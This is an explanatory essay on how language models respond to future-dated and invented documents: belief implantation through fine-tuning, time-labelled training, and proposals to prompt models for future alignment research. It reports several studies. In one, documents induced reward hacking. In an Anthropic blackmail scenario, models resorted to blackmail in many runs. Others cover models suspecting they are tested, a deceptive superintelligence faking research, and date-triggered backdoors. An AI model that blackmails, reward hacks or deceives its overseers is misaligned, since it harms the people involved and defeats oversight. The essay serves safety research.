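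The prompt and the training run probably give different results because the model is asked about the document's reliability only in the prompt, where the model can answer from the notice. The comparison would be closer if the question in the prompt were an ordinary one about the document's subject, such as what temperature to set the oven to, with no mention of whether the document can be trusted.

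One kind of label did work, a system prompt that described the false world, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was real. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations with this prompt instead of on documents. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer treated the claim as true. They suggest the training changed how the model role-plays but not its normal, truthful behaviour.

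Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. The system prompt contained the whole false description, so the model could predict the answers from the prompt, and training did less to store the claim in its weights. But a similar instruction and description at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief without preventing it, except for the egregious claims. The conversational format must therefore have contributed too, perhaps because chat models are trained so much to follow system prompts.

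This suggests that a model can train on text about an invented future without coming to believe it, if the training makes it practise pretending. Labelling a text about the AI Audit Act a "short story" would probably not be enough, at least if the text read like news. This is an inference from documents labelled as false, which lacked other signs of fiction that a story has, such as dialogue and a plot.

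### Claims dated after the cutoff

Both studies include false events from after the model's cutoff. In Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe test, all the implanted claims about such events passed as true, compared with three of the five about earlier events. The later events probably did better because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

The behavioural scores for these claims are harder to interpret. The researchers started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was usually that the event hadn't happened. Llama already treated these versions as plausible before any training, so the scores had little room to rise. A claim about an invented audit law differs because it reports something new.

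When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about the later events, the original model declined about half the time because the event was after its cutoff. The trained model still declined a fifth of the time. The belief scores exclude these refusals. A model can therefore learn about a later event and still say that it can't know about it, much as GPT-5 correctly answered questions about facts it claimed not to know.

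Sutradhar and Roger used bolder fictional claims, such as that the physics laboratory CERN announced the discovery of a new fundamental force in March 2026. They wanted a prompt to make a model believe such claims as effectively as training does. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with the relevant claim stated in a marked field of the system prompt, hoping the model would learn to believe anything in that field. They then put new claims in the field and compared this model with 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

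Sutradhar and Roger mainly measured the share of responses that acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. For most kinds of claim, the special model scored close to the individually trained copies on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. For claims dated after the cutoff, it fell short of them in every test. Their explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events and therefore attributes them to the prompt.

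This is the most direct evidence in either study that models handle later events differently when they appear in the prompt than when they are learned in training, but it isn't evidence of disbelief. The measure counts a response as a failure if it includes a phrase like "according to the provided facts". Such a phrase is sensible when an assistant can't confirm an event, and a model could use it about the audit law while still giving a start-up the useful advice to save for an audit. The model can see where a claim came from when it is in the prompt, but after training it usually can't, and it states the claim as fact.

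The special model also sometimes lost track of where its information came from. In one example, the system prompt stated that Tom Hanks had announced his retirement in February 2026 to focus on his pottery business. When asked about his upcoming films, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the announcement, and it told the user he had none. It also supplied a name for the pottery studio.

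Two further results suggest that a large model will usually treat a news item in its prompt as something it was given. When Sutradhar and Roger rewrote the claims as news articles or policy documents, the specially trained model's score fell from 77 to about 40 percent, because it mentioned the document more often than it had mentioned a bare sentence. A 27-billion-parameter model trained in the same way acted on about 90 percent of the claims, but it did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Further training that rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for not mentioning the prompt raised its scores, but this may only have taught the model to leave out the source.

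### Behaviour and side effects

Training on documents can also change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's tendency to reward hack could make the behaviour more or less common. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Documents reporting that AI agents in 2027 routinely cheat, or never do, might similarly influence a model trained on them, though the effect could be weaker because they would describe a future instead of the model itself.

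Fine-tuning has side effects that make such experiments hard to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger gave their models the names of invented things that appeared in none of the training documents, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B put the chance that these things were real at 0.8 percent, while the copies trained on one false claim put it at 34 percent on average. A model trained on documents about the AI Audit Act might therefore be more likely to believe in other unfamiliar laws mentioned in its prompt.

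A model's actions can also change for unrelated reasons. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, while the version trained to believe its prompt did so in 33 of 240. Telling the trained model that the scenario was a real deployment had no clear effect. It resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without that statement, compared with 8 when the statement was in the marked field, 13 when it was elsewhere in the system prompt and 20 when it was in the user's message. The model suspected a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, so there was little suspicion to remove. To find out whether an invented future had changed a model's actions, an experimenter would need a control model trained on the same number of documents about something else.

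### How far the results reach

Developers often continue training an existing model on real documents written after its original cutoff, and rely on it to absorb the events they describe. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on news from 2023 and 2024 suggest that this works. But developers use large amounts of varied and mostly true text, so this is weak evidence of how a model would treat a single invented event.

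For invented events, the evidence supports the narrower claim that training on thousands of consistent documents can make a model accept a false claim about a time after its cutoff, which it will then use without mentioning a source. The further claim that a late date does not make a model learn less from a document is an inference, based mainly on the notices. If a model learns from a document explicitly labelled as false, a date that only hints at fiction should hardly matter.

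Neither study changed only the date, because the later events also differed from the earlier ones in subject, plausibility and how much the model already knew about them. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, on the same documents about a small town's oven inspections, dated December 2021 for one copy and December 2025 for the other. Both copies would then advise a new bakery on its budget, with no document in the prompt. If the second copy left out the inspection more often, that would show that the fiction discount also applies to documents seen in training.

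## Asking for text from a future year and making the date credible

A user can also ask a model to write a future-dated document instead of supplying one. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers proposed this as a way to speed up work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. If a model could write the papers that researchers will publish years from now, people could use the results today. The proposals require a model that treats the future date as real, and the researchers worried about what such a model might write.

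### Five years of research in advance

In 2022, Adam Jermyn, who later wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Hubinger, described several ways to ask a model for future text. He assumed the model had learned to predict later observations from earlier ones. In the simplest version, the user asks for the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment work, as it will be in five years. In another, the user adds a mild condition, for example that researchers spent more of their time on the questions the user thinks most important. In a version called "ask what to ask", the model predicts what researchers five years from now will wish they had worked on instead. The user can run each version many times and use the answers to choose the next conditions.

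Jermyn only allowed conditions about times after the training data ends, because a model asked for a different past may still include details from the real one. For example, it might describe a history without an industrial revolution and still mention aeroplanes, which are common in its training text. With a future date, the model has no record that contradicts the request.

If five years isn't enough, the user could tell the model that the first batch of research already exists today and ask for another five years. Jermyn rejected this because the most likely explanation for five years of research appearing overnight is a powerful AI. He preferred conditions that would delay such an AI, like a US ban on exporting chip designs.

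Hubinger and colleagues took up the idea in 2023, using the Alignment Forum in 2050 as an example. To answer properly, a model has to infer a plausible course of events up to 2050 and then write what people would post then. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* illustrates this with a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A very capable model would infer how society had changed by then and how long before the impact broadcasting would stop. It would describe a likely world in which the prompt is true. If asked for a lot of paperclips, for example, it would describe somebody buying them in a shop. Similarly, a request for the forum of 2050 should produce the most likely posts, which may not be very good.

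### Whether a prompt can reach a safer world

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought this was the best of the simple ideas for solving alignment but that it could help only a little. Ideally, he argued, researchers would work for decades in a stable environment where no dangerous AI takes over. But a model that predicts text will base a post dated 2050 on the future it predicts. If it predicts that an AI will take over before then, a 2050 post under Wentworth's name will be its prediction of what that AI would write while posing as him.

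A commenter suggested asking instead for a post by someone who has worked for 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment, because the training data includes plenty of fiction set in other worlds. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of that fiction, so it shows only what they imagine someone in a safer world would write.

The commenter answered that a model could interpret a heading such as "a post from a researcher in 2050" as part of a story and follow the conventions of fiction, or as part of a real post and extrapolate from current research. The commenter expected enough detail in the prompt to produce the second interpretation, and expected the same approach to work for the safe environment.

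Wentworth accepted that a model could extrapolate to a later date, but not to a different environment. Forum posts in the training data come from many different dates, so a model could learn how they change and continue the trend to 2050. But they all come from our world, so the model can't learn how writing differs in a world where AI is not going to take over. He concluded that no prompt people could realistically find would lead a model to predict text from such a world, and that the user would have to change the model's internals instead.

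Neither of them had experimental evidence. Wentworth's concession about 2050 seems too generous, because the dates in the training data also stop at the cutoff. If a model has learned that its data collection ended there, the most likely source of a post dated 2050 is someone writing in the present. His claim about safer worlds may be too strong, since the training data describes industries with strict safety rules and countries that gave up a technology. A model might combine these into a fair picture of a safer world. But the research it then wrote would still be limited to what the model itself can work out, and the same is true of research dated 2050.

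Wentworth also measured how much a request asks of the model, in bits:

> bits needed = −log₂ P(no AI takeover)

If the model assigns humanity a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding an AI takeover, picking out a safe future takes 5 bits of information. At one in a million it takes about 20, and the most likely safe futures are then strange ones, in which a nuclear war or an asteroid has stopped AI development. Few of those futures have researchers working as normal. The calculation depends on the model's own probability, which its users may not know. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that asking for text from the future is safe mainly when dangerous AI was already unlikely.

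### Risks of the future and of the present

If a model fully accepts that it is writing in 2050, Hubinger and colleagues fear that it might predict the output of a deceptive superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and hides aims that conflict with theirs. Such an AI would only have to publish misleading alignment research. A human researcher who tried hard to write what a hostile AI would write would be a bad source of advice, so the model doesn't need to be superintelligent to be one either.

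They saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. Given the heading "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a short article and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When asked for the author at the start of the article, it answered "Sophia". The text it had just produced may have led it to predict that the author was an AI, although OpenAI's further training may also have made it more likely to say so.

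Asking many times adds to the risk. If each run independently has a 1 percent chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the user should expect about one bad answer in every 100 runs. But the runs may not be independent. If the model is certain that deceptive AI is coming, or certain that it isn't, extra runs add little risk because the answers will be all bad or all good, though the user may not know which.

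Keeping the model in the present has its own danger. Suppose the user asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem dated today. Let h be the probability that people have produced one by now, and a the probability that a deceptive AI already exists and would fake one. If the solution appears, then

> P(the AI wrote it) = a / (a + h)

With made-up values of 1 in 10,000 for a and 1 in 100 for h, this is about 1 percent. If h is only one in a million, it is 99 percent. So if a request is for something people almost certainly haven't done, a hidden AI becomes the best explanation. A later date raises h, because people have had longer to work, but it also raises a. The safest date depends on whether a or h grows faster, which nobody knows.

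Hubinger and colleagues consider adding conditions that would hold AI back, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. These conditions can slow the growth of a, but they can't reduce a below the probability that such an AI already exists. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* presents a more hopeful view, that carefully written prompts could exclude deceptive characters from the predicted world, but notes that every extra condition makes that world less like ours.

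Unlikeliness alone doesn't make a request dangerous. One reply to Wentworth gave the example of a prompt that lists rain on one day, sun on the next, and so on. Any particular sequence is very improbable, but ordinary weather explains it. By contrast, a person who finds ten coins on a table, all heads up, will assume that somebody arranged them, because chance produces this only once in 1,024 times. A flawless alignment solution that appears overnight is more like the coins, because it also suggests an unusual cause.

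A model that treats the request as fiction mostly avoids these dangers, but it writes only what a present-day author might imagine. Making the date more credible therefore makes the answer more useful and more dangerous. Wentworth still recommended asking for future research if a model with human-level abilities arrived within a month and nobody had a better plan. He would start with dates only a few years away and read each answer before going further.

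### Dates and sources attached to the training text

Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could probably train a model to accept future dates even if it doesn't do so by default. One of their suggestions was to label every training document with its true date and web address. A user who wants text from the forum in 2050 would then supply a label with that date and the forum's address. A story about 2050 written in 2023 would be labelled 2023, so the model could learn to distinguish the dates mentioned in a text from its publication date.

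In early work on this idea, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on news from 2010 to 2018 with a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. It compared this model with one trained on the same news without labels and with a set of nine models, one for each year. All of them had to fill in missing names and dates in news from 2019 and 2020, and complete statements about facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. The first two columns give F1 scores, which measure the answers' overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

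| Training | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2019–20 | Perplexity on news (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No year label | 27.8 | 19.8 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 26.7 | 21.8 | 23.30 |
| Year label on each text | 29.5 | 22.2 | 13.58 |

The labels helped on years that the model had never seen in a label, because the labelled model more often carried forward facts that hadn't changed. No model predicted any of the facts that changed after 2018. The comparison is also imperfect, because all the models started from one that Google had trained on web text collected in April 2019.

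Dhingra and colleagues also tested how confidence changes with the date. They took facts that the models answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward to 2029. All the models became less confident in the old answer, but the labelled model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. On 86 further questions, the labelled model was more uncertain about where a future NBA All-Star Game will take place than about where the Space Needle will be. Its uncertainty about facts that rarely or never change stayed about level until 2022 and then rose, even though a fact such as the Space Needle's location is no more likely to change after 2022.

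This is fairly good evidence that a model trained with true labels treats the next few years as a continuation of the past. It doesn't show that the model would write good research for 2050, because that would require predicting decades ahead, including the kind of change that all the models missed.

The labels also have to be accurate. Hubinger and colleagues want developers to promise never to train the model on a false label, and to make that promise as visible to the model as possible. Otherwise the model may treat a label that says 2050 as an error or a trick. The promise is difficult to keep because the recorded dates of web pages and scanned journals are sometimes wrong.

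### Training in order of date

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model may read a page from 2020 before one from 2012. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on older text first and newer text later. Each new batch would then be later than anything the model had already seen, so a request for text from after the cutoff would resemble what it had done throughout training.

But if the data advances a day at a time, the model practises predicting only the next day, and advancing it ten years at a time leaves very few examples. Hubinger and colleagues think many short predictions could be chained into a long one, but are less sure that a model trained on short steps would make a long jump directly.

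*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models lose more accuracy when they are trained on past text and tested on later text than the reverse. Dhingra and colleagues saw the same with their single-year models. They also found that a model trained further on only the newest year forgot older facts. Mixing old and new text in equal parts largely prevented this in the model with year labels, but the training is then no longer strictly chronological.

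Other developers have separated training data by date to stop models from using later knowledge. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, their system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This reduced errors from later knowledge by up to 15 percent. A question dated 2050 would leave every model on, but the system would still only have knowledge from text up to 2024.

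Such models could still help to test requests for future text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly cutoffs, each trained to follow instructions. A researcher could ask one of the older models for a forum post from five years after its cutoff and compare the answer with what people actually posted. This would test Jermyn's simplest proposal without a five-year wait.

### Evidence inside the prompt

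A user who can't retrain the model can still add supporting documents. In the invented example of the audit law, these ruled out fiction but left a test as the most likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest adding statements that well-known researchers have signed cryptographically. If the model can check the signature, it can confirm who signed the statement but not when, since the signer can write any date.

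Agreement between sources may even make some models more suspicious. One reason Mythos 5 gave for calling a real person simulated in its security evaluation was that GitHub and another source both gave dates in 2026. It called a "coherent, time-shifted 'internet'" the mark of a high-quality simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found this kind of argument in only about 1 percent of its justifications. But in an experiment where they told models to investigate whether the person was real, Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the person was simulated, while other models often concluded the opposite. The search results in that experiment were themselves simulated, so it is unclear what a sensible model should have concluded.

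Stating the date in the system prompt takes much less effort, and many models already receive it this way. Zahran and colleagues list Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI among the developers whose open models insert the date automatically. Some companies that host models add it too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called one model with an empty system prompt and no internet access, and it still gave the current date.

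The date in this position normally comes from a computer's clock, so it is nearly always true and a model has good reason to trust it. But anyone who runs an open model can set the clock to 2050. The model may also repeat the date without applying it, as OLMo 2 1B did when it kept its old verb tenses, or treat the date as a sign that it is being tested, as Gemini did.

Explaining the gap between the training cutoff and the current date may work better than stating the date alone. The operator of GPT-4o could write: "Your training data ends in October 2023. Today is 15 October 2025. People have used you throughout that time, so expect documents about events you don't know of." This gives the model an ordinary reason for unfamiliar news. In some experiments, models applied a date only after the prompt spelled out its consequences. Those results support this approach, but the experiments didn't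 test whether models disbelieve dates after the cutoff.

Live search gives the model evidence that the user didn't write. It helped Gemini 3 accept the headlines Karpathy had shown it, and a search for the AI Audit Act would find no such law. A search would find nothing from the forum of 2050, so a developer would have to invent the results, perhaps with a second AI. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the first model might recognise the second one's writing and start predicting what that AI would write instead of what the future world would produce.

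### Changing what post-training teaches

Post-training is probably the most direct way to get a model to believe real dates. Developers can include conversations with recent dates in which the assistant treats new documents as ordinary, and take the sample answers from a teacher model that doesn't doubt the date. Google DeepMind's results suggest that replacing sceptical answers with ones from such a teacher works better than deleting them. Training on real text from after the original cutoff also helps, because it shows the model that its training data can extend past that cutoff.

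The training examples should also include false reports with true dates, so that the model learns to accept the date but still question the reports. A model whose sense of the year is easy to change may also be easier to attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a manipulated year can trigger a backdoor.

### What false dates cost

Live search helps make a date credible only when the date is true. Metadata, system prompts and post-training can also make a false date credible, but this relies on trust the model has developed from true dates.

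Suppose a model sees 1,000 late-dated notices from its developer during training, and 990 are true. With no other evidence, the model should be about 99 percent confident in a new notice. If the developer adds 990 invented notices to steer the model's behaviour, 990 of 1,990 are true, and that confidence should fall to about 50 percent, even when the new notice is true. Anthropic's message to Claude Opus 5 about the suspension in June 2026 was useful only if the model believed it, and a model that had learned to expect invented notices would have good reason to deny the suspension despite the message.

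Hubinger and colleagues think developers can keep this trust by using false labels only in tests and never in training. This works if the model has learned to predict only its training data, but false labels could be a problem even outside training if it has learned to predict any text that looks similar. Tests can also end up in training data, because researchers publish their invented documents and explain why they wrote them, and later models may train on those papers. A future model that has read about the AI Audit Act could recognise the next invented law more easily.

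Users can avoid the deception by openly asking for a prediction, such as "Write the post you would expect to see on this forum in 2050." The model then doesn't have to believe that 2050 has arrived, and ChatGPT-4's Oscar stories suggest that it could still draw on its real knowledge. But this doesn't remove the danger that worried Jermyn and Wentworth. If the model expects AI systems to write the forum's posts in 2050, an honest prediction will still imitate an AI system.
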